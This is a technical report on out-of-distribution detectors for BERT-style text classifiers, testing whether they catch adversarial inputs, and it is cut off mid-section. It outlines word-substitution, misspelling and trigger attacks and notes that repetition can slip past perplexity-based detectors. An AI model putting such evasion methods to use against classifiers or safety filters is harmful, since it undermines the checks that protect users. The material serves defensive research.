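# Out-of-distribution detection for text classifiers and how it handles adversarial inputs

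## What are out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs, and how is a detector judged?

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed list of classes, such as spam and not spam, or positive and negative reviews. It learns from labelled examples and tends to work well on new text that resembles them. In use, it also receives text that doesn't. Some of this text is out-of-distribution (OOD), which means it differs from the training data in source, style, topic or class. Some is adversarial text, which a person has altered to make the classifier get it wrong, often by changing only a few words.

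An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and flags inputs that are unlike the training data. Researchers designed these detectors for stray text rather than attacks. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". The 2016 paper left adversarial inputs to a separate work. Researchers therefore have to test whether the same detectors catch adversarial text. Most direct tests date from 2022 and 2023 and used classifiers based on BERT, a 2018 language model, or its close relatives.

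### One classifier, four inputs

A classifier that sorts movie reviews into positive and negative might use the base-size version of BERT. Software first splits the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a special marker at the front. Each token gets a vector, a list of 768 numbers, which the model's twelve layers update in turn using information from the other tokens. The vector a layer produces is called an embedding. A single embedding for the whole text can be either the front marker's vector or the average of all the tokens' vectors. Chiang and Lee (2022) tried both in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*.

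A last linear step turns the final embedding into one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With a logit of 2 for positive and −1 for negative, the exponentials are 7.39 and 0.37, so positive gets 7.39/7.76, or about 0.95. Raising the positive logit by 1 increases its probability to 0.98. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that because the exponential grows so fast, small changes in the logits can shift the probabilities a great deal, and the top probability is a poor guide to how much to trust an answer. Their handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The movie classifier's two probabilities also always sum to one, so it cannot answer "neither".

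Now give it four inputs, all invented for illustration:

- "A slow start, but the last hour is superb." (an ordinary movie review)
- "The soup was cold and nobody apologised." (a restaurant review)
- "Can I deduct the rent on a home office?" (a tax question)
- "A gradual start, but the last hour is splendid." (the movie review again, with two words swapped; suppose that the label goes from positive to negative)

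The ordinary review is in-distribution (ID) because it comes from the same source and task as the training data. The tax question is OOD under any definition, since neither label fits it. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal version in which the training texts have labels from 1 to K, and the test data may also include texts from an extra class, K+1, which covers everything the classifier has no label for. Here K is 2, and the tax question falls into class 3.

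Whether the restaurant review is OOD depends on the definition. Under the K+1 definition it is not, because "negative" is a valid label for it. Chiang and Lee count any different dataset as OOD, and Yelp restaurant reviews are one of the OOD sets for their movie-review classifiers. A detector that flags the review is therefore correct by their definition but raises a false alarm by the K+1 definition. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish semantic shift (the tax question) from background shift (the restaurant review). Their classifier trained on IMDB movie reviews was right on 95.4% of Yelp reviews, 0.1 percentage points below its accuracy on movie reviews, so a detector that flags the restaurant review has probably not caught a mistake.

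Researchers have to choose what counts as in-distribution. IMDB and SST-2 are both collections of movie reviews with the same two labels, but IMDB's reviews are long and SST-2's are short. Chiang and Lee point out that one can treat SST-2 as OOD for IMDB because of the length, or as the same distribution because of the shared subject and labels.

The fourth input is adversarial because somebody changed it to cause an error and succeeded. It is still a movie review, and the label "positive" still fits. Whether a text is OOD depends instead on where it comes from, so a text can be both OOD and adversarial. The restaurant review would be both if somebody swapped two of its words to flip its predicted label.

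Some writers count every adversarial input as OOD. Two surveys, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), divide distribution shift into semantic shift and covariate shift, a broad term for changes in the inputs themselves. The earlier survey and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) both list adversarial examples under covariate shift, alongside changes of domain and style. This grouping is defensible because ordinary reviewers do not choose their words by trial and error against a classifier, but it does not establish whether a given detector responds to both adversarial inputs and other kinds of shift. Chiang and Lee keep adversarial and OOD inputs separate because a system should handle them differently. If it identifies an input as adversarial, it can try to undo the change and then classify the text. If the input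 is OOD, they argue, it should make no prediction.

### What makes a text adversarial

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, give a definition that most of the later tests fit. Write F for the classifier, F* for an oracle that always gives the true label, x for the original text and x_adv for the altered one. Then x_adv is a successful adversarial example if

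F*(x) = F(x) ≠ F(x_adv), and C_i(x, x_adv) = 1 for every constraint i.

An altered text is an adversarial example if the classifier labeled the original correctly, gives the altered text a different label, and the two texts are similar enough to pass every similarity test the attack imposes. This definition excludes altered versions of reviews the classifier already got wrong, as well as attacks that fail to change the label. Test sets for detectors usually contain only successful attacks, although Yoo and colleagues note that including failed attempts may be closer to real conditions.

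The constraints carry a lot of weight here. Nothing else in the formula guarantees that the new label is wrong. If an edit turns praise into insult, the classifier *should* change its answer. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sort the constraints that attacks use into four types:

- semantics: the meaning stays the same;
- grammaticality: the edit adds no errors;
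- overlap: few characters change;
- non-suspicion: a reader would not guess that anyone had tampered with the text.

The requirements an adversarial input must meet depend on the attacker's goal. A student trying to fool a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, while someone distributing an illegal PDF to willing readers doesn't need to worry about arousing suspicion.

Attack software has to check these things automatically, and it often does so badly. A usual method is to encode both sentences as vectors with a separate model and require a minimum similarity between them. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate how well the altered texts kept the original meaning, on a scale of 1 to 5, and proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. Texts from two leading attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70. In one case, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike",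 which hardly expresses the same opinion of the film. When Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints to match human judgement, the success rate of one attack fell from over 80% to under 20%. Some valid examples survive, such as a one-word change from "film" to "films" that flipped a BERT classifier's label. This matters when judging a detector, because one that flags the badly altered texts may be reacting to strange English that a careful attacker would avoid.

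Three families of attack come up in the tests.

Character-level attacks misspell words in ways that people can still understand. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of "beuatiful" for "beautiful".

Word-substitution attacks swap words for near-synonyms until the classifier's label changes. Detector tests repeatedly use four of them: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj (a stricter variant of TextFooler). *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing about 6% of the words. The result is old and the attack's constraints were loose, but it explains why so much detection work concentrates on word-substitution attacks.

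Fixed-trigger attacks add the same short string of tokens to any input to force a chosen prediction. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) defined them in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. According to *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), which aims to produce natural-sounding triggers, early triggers were ungrammatical strings that simple rules can catch.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

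Nearly every detector computes a detection score for each input and compares it with a threshold. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score. In this report, a higher score means a more unusual input. Many papers, including the one by Arora and colleagues, use the opposite but equivalent convention and flag inputs that score below the threshold.

Suppose a detector gives these scores to eight inputs, four normal and four anomalous. The numbers are made up.

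| Input | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tax question | anomalous (OOD) | 0.90 |
| Restaurant review A | anomalous (OOD) | 0.60 |
| Restaurant review B | anomalous (OOD) | 0.50 |
| Movie review 1 | normal | 0.45 |
| Movie review 2 | normal | 0.20 |
| Movie review with two swapped words | anomalous (adversarial) | 0.15 |
| Movie review 3 | normal | 0.10 |
| Movie review 4 | normal | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.40, the detector flags four inputs, three of which are anomalous. The true positive rate (TPR), the share of anomalous inputs that it flags, is 3/4. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of normal inputs that it flags, is 1/4. With a threshold of 0.12, the detector also catches the altered review, which raises TPR to 4/4, but it flags movie reviews 1 and 2, so FPR doubles to 2/4. Some papers report a single pair of these rates. For example, *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park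 and Lee, 2020) reports a TPR of up to 99% with an FPR under 2% in most cases, for a detector that specifically targets fixed triggers.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot TPR against FPR at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so it is easy to compute by hand. The table contains 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs. The tax question and the restaurant reviews each score higher than all four normal reviews, which accounts for 12 pairs. The altered review scores higher than only movie reviews 3 and 4, which adds 2 more. The AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

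The AUROC can also be computed separately for each kind of anomaly. On the OOD inputs alone, the detector ranks all 12 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 1. On the adversarial input alone, it ranks 2 of 4 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. The combined AUROC of 0.875 hid this failure to detect the altered text. One adversarial input is far too few to measure anything, but the arithmetic works the same way with thousands, so an AUROC means little unless one knows which anomalies went into it.

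AUROC also doesn't account for how rare anomalies are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that it is not ideal when one class greatly outnumbers the other. Papers also differ in which class they call "positive". This doesn't affect AUROC if the sign of the scores is flipped along with the classes, but it does affect error rates at a fixed operating point. Lang and colleagues note that papers usually treat ID text as positive, so "FPR at 95% TPR" is the share of anomalies the detector misses when it lets 95% of normal text pass. Arora and colleagues report nearly the reverse, the share of normal text the detector flags when it catches 95% of the anomalies. With 100% in place of 95%, the same scores in the table give a rate of 25% by the first definition, because letting every normal review pass means missing one anomaly in four, and 50% by the second, because catching every anomaly means flagging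 two normal reviews in four.

### Detecting a change and classifying in spite of it

A system can also handle an altered review by labelling it correctly without flagging it, which is called robust classification. Pruthi and colleagues put a word-recognition model before the classifier to correct misspellings, such as changing "beuatiful" back to "beautiful". A single well-chosen character edit cut a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the correction step raised it to 75%.

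Flagging an adversarial input is sometimes better than labeling it correctly. Yoo and colleagues give the example of a company that mines reviews to learn what its customers think. The company would rather discard an attacker's text, even if the label is right, because the text contains no information about customers' opinions.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that in the worst case, detecting adversarial inputs is mostly no easier than classifying them correctly. A classifier is robust at distance ε if it gives the right label to every version of an input within that distance. A detector is robust at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each version within ε. The theorem shows that a detector robust at ε can be converted into a classifier robust at ε/2.

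The movie review can illustrate the proof, with distance measured in synonym swaps. Suppose a detector is robust to two swaps and an attacker makes one. If the detector accepts the altered review, the detector's label is correct by assumption. If it rejects the altered review, we search all texts one swap away from that review for one the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original review is among them and the detector accepts it. Any text the search finds is at most two swaps from the original, so the detector's label for it is also correct. This gives a classifier that is robust to one swap, but the computation needed for the search grows very rapidly with the number of swaps. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields an equally impractical detector at ε.

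Tramèr used the theorem to check the plausibility of results claimed for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, which is a good reason to doubt them. The check does not apply directly to a high AUROC on a batch of pre-generated TextFooler outputs, because the theorem covers every alteration an attacker could make and the AUROC is an average over one batch. A detector can score very well on that batch and still miss a rewording that an attacker finds by searching for one.

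## What kinds of unusual text were these detectors built to flag?

According to Lang and colleagues, OOD detection for text is most often used in dialogue systems. A banking assistant, for example, sorts each request into one of a fixed list of intents, such as checking a balance or moving money, and then acts on it. Users don't know the list, so they will ask for things that aren't on it. An ordinary classifier picks one of its intents anyway, and the assistant gives an irrelevant reply.

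Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) built a test for this problem in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. It has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents and 1,200 out-of-scope requests that fit none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Crowd workers wrote both kinds, so they are similar in style and often in topic. A request is out-of-scope only because the list has no intent for it, so the sports question would become in-scope if the developers added a sports intent.

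A BERT classifier chose the right intent for 96.9% of in-scope requests. It recognised only 40.3% of out-of-scope requests when trained with 100 examples of them as a 151st class. Rejecting requests when its top probability fell below a threshold raised that to 52.3%, and the best system tested reached 66%. Larson and colleagues consider missing an out-of-scope request worse than raising a false alarm, because a miss produces a completely wrong response, while a false alarm only makes the user try again.

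A different problem arises when a company uses a classifier trained on movie reviews to classify book reviews. The labels still apply, but much of the vocabulary is new. A warning is useful only if the classifier's accuracy drops.

### Semantic and background shift

The out-of-scope request is an example of semantic shift, and the book review is an example of background shift. Arora and colleagues define these shifts by dividing a text's features into two kinds. Semantic features, φ_s, vary with the label, like the words "best" and "beautifully" in a positive review. Background features, φ_b, are equally common under every label, like "movie" in movie reviews and "book" in book reviews. The two shifts often happen together, so Arora and colleagues label each case by the larger one.

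The split leads to a prediction about detectors. If the two parts are independent, the probability of label y for text x is

p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_b | y) p(φ_s | y) p(y) ∝ p(φ_s | y) p(y).

The background term drops out because it is the same for every label. A classifier's confidence should therefore respond to semantic shift but not to background shift. The probability of the text itself, p(x) = p(φ_s) p(φ_b), includes both terms, so it should respond to both.

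Arora and colleagues tested this on 14 pairs of datasets. Their confidence detector, which they call a calibration method, used the maximum softmax probability of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Their density estimation method used perplexity under GPT-2, a 2019 language model of similar size. They fine-tuned both models only on the in-distribution data.

The semantic shift tests used some classes of a dataset for training and the rest for testing. The datasets were news categories and DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia topics. The background shift tests paired up three sets of reviews and three sets of natural language inference (NLI) examples. In NLI, the classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis. The table gives each detector's AUROC and, for background shift, the change in the classifier's accuracy in percentage points.

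| Training data | OOD data | Shift | Confidence | Perplexity | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 classes | News, 36 other classes | semantic | 0.789 | 0.602 | – |
| DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, 10 other classes | semantic | 0.888 | 0.754 | – |
| SST-2 | IMDB | background | 0.662 | 0.979 | −1.8 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | background | 0.575 | 0.987 | +0.6 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | background | 0.826 | 0.969 | −6.3 |
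| IMDB | Yelp | background | 0.671 | 0.779 | −0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | background | 0.859 | 0.989 | −9.3 |
| Yelp | IMDB | background | 0.618 | 0.866 | −5.0 |
| SNLI | RTE | background | 0.787 | 0.946 | −22.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | background | 0.756 | 0.967 | −12.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | background | 0.451 | 0.812 | +6.9 |
| RTE | MNLI | background | 0.555 | 0.814 | +2.2 |
| MNLI | SNLI | background | 0.561 | 0.757 | −4.4 |
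| MNLI | RTE | background | 0.765 | 0.680 | −8.3 |

Confidence outperformed perplexity on both semantic pairs, while perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background pairs. The background result is better supported, because perplexity also did better on all 20 pairings of five MNLI genres, such as fiction and telephone speech, where confidence scored between 0.453 and 0.592. The semantic result comes from only two pairs, and on DBPedia perplexity does better by another measure, raising fewer false alarms when thresholds are set to catch 95% of the OOD texts.

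Confidence scores detected background shift best when the classifier lost accuracy on the new text, as with SNLI and RTE. They were close to chance when accuracy held up, as with SST-2 and Yelp. This makes sense, since a classifier that handles the new text well is likely to be confident about it.

Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift*, argue that a detector should not flag background shift, because it would keep texts from the classifier that the classifier could have labelled. *ClusterMine* (2025), a paper on images, likewise describes the ideal detector as sensitive to semantic shift and robust to covariate shift. But the SNLI classifier lost 22.6 points on RTE, and a warning would have been useful there. This pair is not purely background shift, since RTE also merges two of SNLI's three labels. Arora and colleagues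 suggest adapting the classifier when background shift dominates, but they see a case for abstaining in areas such as healthcare, where mistakes do more harm.

### Challenge data

Arora and colleagues also tested their detectors on eight challenge datasets designed to expose classifiers' shortcuts. They trained the detectors on IMDB for the first dataset below, which contains modified IMDB reviews, and on MNLI for the other seven.

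| Challenge set | Content | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual IMDB | small edits that reverse the reviewer's opinion | 0.637 | 0.535 |
| HANS | template sentences that share many words, but the premise does not imply the hypothesis | 0.550 | 0.983 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 0.605 | 0.445 |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 0.617 | 0.424 |
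| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | 0.516 | 0.196 |
| Spelling errors | random misspelling of one word in the premise | 0.577 | 0.439 |
| Antonyms | near-identical sentences with opposite meanings | 0.553 | 0.045 |
| Numerical reasoning | sentence pairs that turn on quantities | 0.758 | 0.275 |

The results are poor except for perplexity on HANS and, to a lesser degree, confidence on numerical reasoning. Confidence fails because the classifier has learned a shortcut, for example that sentences sharing many words probably agree. Challenge data keeps the shortcut's cue but changes the right answer, so the classifier gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Perplexity fails on the negation and word-overlap sets because the added phrase is short and leaves most of the text unchanged.

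Several perplexity scores are far below 0.5, which means the language model assigns higher probability to the altered text than to ordinary text. Language models give high probability to repetition, and these sets contain a lot of it. Reversing the score would correct these results but ruin the one on HANS. Arora and colleagues point out that an attacker could use repetition to get past a perplexity-based detector.

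The alterations are detectable, though. A simple word-counting classifier trained on examples of the altered text scored at least 0.973 on all seven NLI sets, but even it scored only 0.775 on the counterfactual reviews.

Challenge data is the closest these tests come to adversarial input, because it was written or altered to exploit a weakness, sometimes by changing only a few words. But it wasn't made by searching for changes that fool a particular classifier. For example, examples in the spelling set have a random word misspelled, while the character-level attack by Pruthi and colleagues searches for the edit that most harms the classifier's prediction. Every classifier is also tested on the same challenge examples and gets some of them right, whereas detector tests on attacks usually include only the examples that fooled the classifier.

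The counterfactual reviews also differ from attacks because their correct label changes, whereas a word-substitution attack is supposed to preserve it. *Cold-Start Data Selection for Few-shot Language Model Fine-tuning* (2022), which uses the reviews as a test set, explains that annotators had to flip the sentiment while leaving most of the review unchanged. Poor detection of challenge data is a reason to test these detectors on attacks, but it does not predict the results.

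### Eight detectors on the same classifier

Detectors can also use signals other than confidence and perplexity. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran et al., 2023) compares eight methods that need no OOD examples and no changes to a trained classifier. Four use the classifier's outputs (maximum softmax probability, energy, ReAct and KL-Matching), one uses gradients (GradNorm), and three use embeddings (DICE, ViM and k-nearest neighbours, or KNN). All eight came from research on images.

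In the first of two experiments, Baran and colleagues trained RoBERTa to sort news headlines into seven categories. They then tested it on text that people would judge increasingly different from those headlines, and on nonsense headlines, each made of random words from a single category. The table gives AUROC for the baseline, for KNN (the best method on every row) and for the worst of the eight methods.

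| Test text | Softmax probability | KNN | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines from ten other categories | 0.742 | 0.801 | 0.582 |
| Tweets on similar topics | 0.748 | 0.929 | 0.540 |
| SST-2 movie reviews | 0.842 | 0.964 | 0.609 |
| IMDB movie reviews | 0.966 | 0.998 | 0.766 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.953 | 0.995 | 0.844 |
| Text in other languages | 0.951 | 0.996 | 0.693 |
| Nonsense from the seven training categories | 0.590 | 0.676 | 0.506 |
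| Nonsense from the ten other categories | 0.805 | 0.887 | 0.604 |

The detectors did worst on nonsense made from familiar words, which a person would spot immediately. Baran and colleagues conclude that the classifier still behaves much like a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a text but not their order. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) uses shuffled movie reviews as a "far OOD" test, but these reviews may be far from normal only for a human reader.

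The second experiment separated the two kinds of shift. For semantic shift, classifiers learned topics within one broad subject (computers, politics or sports) and were then tested on posts about another. The baseline's AUROC ranged from 0.898 to 0.957 and ViM's from 0.973 to 0.986. For background shift between SST-2, IMDB and Yelp, the baseline scored 0.757 to 0.916 and KNN scored 0.847 to 0.985. Energy, ReAct and GradNorm beat the baseline on semantic shift but had no clear advantage on background shift, and DICE fell as low as 0.268.

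These numbers also depend on details of training. For a classifier trained on SST-2 and tested on Yelp, Baran and colleagues report 0.757 for maximum softmax probability, while Arora and colleagues report 0.575 using the same method and the same size of RoBERTa. The two groups used different learning rates and training lengths, which may explain some of the gap. At 0.182, the gap is larger than the 0.121 by which KNN beat the baseline on that pair, so small differences between methods tested in separate papers are weak evidence that one method is better.

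### What a detector can learn from

Lang and colleagues classify detectors by the data available to their developers, and they concentrate on semantic shift.

- **OOD examples are available.** The developer can train an extra class, as Larson and colleagues did, or train the classifier to be unsure about the OOD examples.
- **Only labelled in-distribution examples are available.** Most research falls here, including the eight methods above. Some methods in this group create artificial OOD examples for training.
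- **Only unlabelled in-distribution text is available.** The developer can still model what normal text looks like, for example with a language model. Lang and colleagues found little work on this setting in language research.

OOD examples help most when they resemble what users will send. When Larson and colleagues raised the number of out-of-scope training requests from 100 to 250, the share of out-of-scope requests that BERT caught rose from 40.3% to 59.2%. They also tested a two-stage system that first classifies a request as in or out of scope, but it caught only 40.4%, even with 14,750 Wikipedia sentences as additional out-of-scope examples. Good examples are also hard to collect, since only about 69% of the requests that workers wrote to be out of scope actually were out of scope.

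Some of this work uses adversarial techniques to create training data. Lang and colleagues describe OutFlip, a 2021 method that adapts an attack called HotFlip to turn normal sentences into artificial OOD examples. Training a detector on these examples does not test whether it can catch an attack.

The 2025 survey by Costache and colleagues sorts the problem by what the developer knows about the classes. A developer may have labelled examples of a class, unlabelled background examples, only the class's name, or no idea that the class exists. For example, the developer of a news classifier built before December 2019 would not have known about COVID-19. Classes known only by name have become easier to handle, because a model that follows instructions can often sort text into a class from its name or description alone. The developer may then only need to add a class to the list to cover text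 that would once have been OOD.

Costache and colleagues want systems that also group the rejected texts, propose new classes and keep learning, but they found no complete framework of this kind for text classification. Background shift still affects larger models. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, large language models tolerate mild shifts but can degrade abruptly when the text switches to another language or to highly specialised jargon.

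### Calling any second dataset OOD

According to Lang and colleagues, researchers get OOD test examples by paying people to write or label them, holding some classes out of training, or borrowing a different dataset. Borrowing is the cheapest, but it can make detection look much easier than it is.

Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, tested detection both on datasets borrowed from other tasks and on a class held out from the same dataset. They trained classifiers to keep texts of the same class close together, then scored new texts by Mahalanobis distance. The average AUROC was 0.995 on the borrowed datasets. With a held-out class, the same method scored 0.766 on question types and 0.785 on newsgroup topics, and none of the methods they compared passed 0.80. The first result is a poor guide to everyday use because, as Arora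 and colleagues note, people rarely send a system text meant for a completely different task.

Held-out classes also vary in difficulty. Sports posts are easy to tell from computer posts, but posts on closely related topics are harder to tell apart. *Text Meets Topology* (2025), which studies networks of linked documents, therefore uses a language model to pick held-out classes that are similar or dissimilar to the training classes, in addition to the usual random selection.

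Papers also disagree about which datasets are OOD to each other. *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples* (2023) found that some work applies the term to different datasets for the same task, and other work to subsets of a single dataset. SST-2 and IMDB, the two sets of movie reviews, show how far this goes:

- Zhou and colleagues do not count them as OOD to each other, because the labels are the same. *Semantic Role Labeling Guided Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) follows that rule.
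- *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) trains on the same four datasets as Zhou and colleagues but treats any pair of them as OOD, including this one.
- *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (2021) also calls the pair OOD, but there the classifier is supposed to label the new reviews correctly, not reject them.

In the versions used by Baran and colleagues, SST-2 texts average 9.5 words and IMDB reviews average 231. Arora and colleagues showed how much this difference can affect a score. With IMDB as the training data, they scored each text by its total log-probability, which falls with every additional word. The short SST-2 texts all looked extremely normal, and the AUROC was close to 0. Averaging the log-probability over the words, as perplexity does, raised the AUROC to 0.969.

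Reversing a detector's score turns an AUROC near 0 into one near 1, so a detector that did little more than count words could separate SST-2 from IMDB almost perfectly. It would be useless against word substitution, which barely changes a review's length.

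## How do detectors use the classifier's own confidence?

A classifier computes a top probability for every text it labels, so a detector can use that number without extra computation. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this as a baseline in 2016, and five years later *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* still called it "nontrivial to surpass". Temperature scaling and the energy score use the same logits as the top probability but combine them differently. Outlier exposure keeps the top probability as the score but retrains the classifier to lower it for unusual text.

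### Maximum softmax probability

For a text x, the maximum softmax probability is

MSP(x) = max_k p(k | x)

and the detector flags x if this falls below a threshold, so its detection score is −MSP(x). The top probability falls when the leading classes have similar logits. This might happen with a tax question whose words favour neither label, or with an ordinary review that praises the acting and pans the script. With K classes it cannot fall below 1/K, so the movie classifier is always at least 50% sure.

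The classifier's top probability is a poor guide to whether its answer is right, but a detector only needs it to be lower for unusual texts than for normal ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a simple IMDB classifier that averages word vectors. Its top probability averaged 62% on product reviews and distinguished them from IMDB reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. The top probability also separated the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.82. A low value can therefore mean either that a text is unusual or that it is normal but hard to classify.

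The method did less well on other text. With held-out classes, the AUROC was 0.92 and 0.95 on two sets of Reuters news stories but only 0.75 on newsgroup posts. The weakest text result came from a model that labels parts of speech in newspaper articles. On blog posts, its average top probability was 93% and the AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.80 on tweets. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the lower score to style, since blogs read more like newspapers than tweets do. Blogs also use the same parts of speech as newspapers, so some of the model's confidence may have been justified.

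A classifier can also be confident without justification. The last step from embedding to logits is linear, so doubling an embedding's length roughly doubles its logits. Logits of 2 and −1 become 4 and −2, which raises the top probability from 0.95 to 0.998, even if no training text lies nearby. A request like "Which superb hotels allow dogs?" is not a review, but the word "superb" might be enough for a sentiment classifier to label it "positive" with high confidence.

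### Pretrained transformers against older models

How often this happens depends on the classifier. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared 11 models as OOD detectors, all using the maximum softmax probability. Four were pretrained transformers, models like BERT that learn from a large amount of unlabelled text before they learn the task. The others were older models that counted words, averaged word vectors, or fed word vectors into a recurrent network (LSTM) or a convolutional one (ConvNet). The word vectors came from two ready-made collections, word2vec and GloVe.

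Hendrycks and colleagues trained every model on SST-2 movie reviews. The OOD texts came from five sources: newsgroup posts, image captions, the English half of a translation dataset, and sentence pairs from RTE and SNLI. The table gives averages over the five for some of the models. "False alarms" is the share of normal reviews flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD texts, so random guessing would give 95%.

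| Model | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 88.4% | 0.542 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 92.2% | 0.493 |
| ConvNet with GloVe | 63.1% | 0.725 |
| DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) | 42.5% | 0.831 |
| BERT, base size | 33.0% | 0.881 |
| BERT, large size | 30.5% | 0.884 |
| RoBERTa, large size | 43.0% | 0.887 |

The transformers were clearly better. On newsgroup posts the word-count model had an AUROC of 0.17, so it was usually *more* confident about posts on motorcycles and computer hardware than about movie reviews. But even the best transformer flagged about three in ten normal reviews. RoBERTa had the highest AUROC of the four transformers but also the most false alarms, so the ranking depends on the measure.

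Hendrycks and colleagues reject the explanation that transformers detect better because they classify better. In their results, the LSTM with word2vec classified 87.5% of SST-2 reviews correctly, compared with 80.6% for the word-count model, yet it was the worse detector. They suggest that varied pretraining data helps, but note that it cannot fully explain the difference, because GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion.

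This result is limited to five OOD sources that are all very different from movie reviews. On closer text, such as IMDB, the same method did much worse in Arora and colleagues' tests of RoBERTa. Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately excluded adversarial examples because they considered them often disconnected from real-world performance. A later paper, *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022), weakens the broader claim that pretraining makes models robust. In its comparison of ten models, transformers were less robust than older models when part of the data was noisy, but the comparison did not measure detection.

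### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before the softmax:

p(k; T) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a larger T makes the probabilities more even. Developers often choose T on held-out normal data so that a classifier's probabilities match its accuracy. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) instead used T to separate normal images from OOD ones, and tried values up to 1,000.

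A high temperature can help because it changes which inputs look most confident. Take two texts with logits (3, 2, −7) and (3, 1, 1). At T = 1 their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79, so the first looks more unusual. At T = 10 they are 0.44 and 0.38, and the order reverses. For very large T,

p_max ≈ 1/K + (z_max − z̄) / (K·T)

where z̄ is the average logit. The detector then ranks texts by how far the top logit stands above the average one, while the ordinary softmax mostly reflects the gap to the closest rival. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that follow-up studies reached a similar explanation of why the method works, and that this led to detectors that use the largest logit directly.

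For a classifier with two classes, such as positive and negative sentiment, though, changing the temperature T alone doesn't improve detection. The top probability is 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)), where g is the gap between the logits. A larger gap gives a larger probability at every temperature, so changing T changes the scores but not their ranking or the AUROC.

The second step of ODIN, Liang and colleagues' method, changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, which tends to have a stronger effect on normal images than on OOD ones. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the two steps together cut the share of OOD images let through from 34.7% to 4.3% for one image classifier, but only from 38.9% to 23.4% for another. The second step does not carry over directly to text, because words are discrete and can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can.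 Liang and colleagues also tuned the settings for each OOD dataset on 1,000 of its own images. They report that the choice of tuning images seems unimportant, but a developer who doesn't know what unusual text to expect has no such sample.

An OOD text still passes at any temperature if it pushes one logit far above the others.

### The energy score

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Consider a classifier with three classes:

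| Logits | Top probability | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 | 4.07 |
| (1, −2, −3) | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| (4, 4, 0) | 0.50 | 4.70 |

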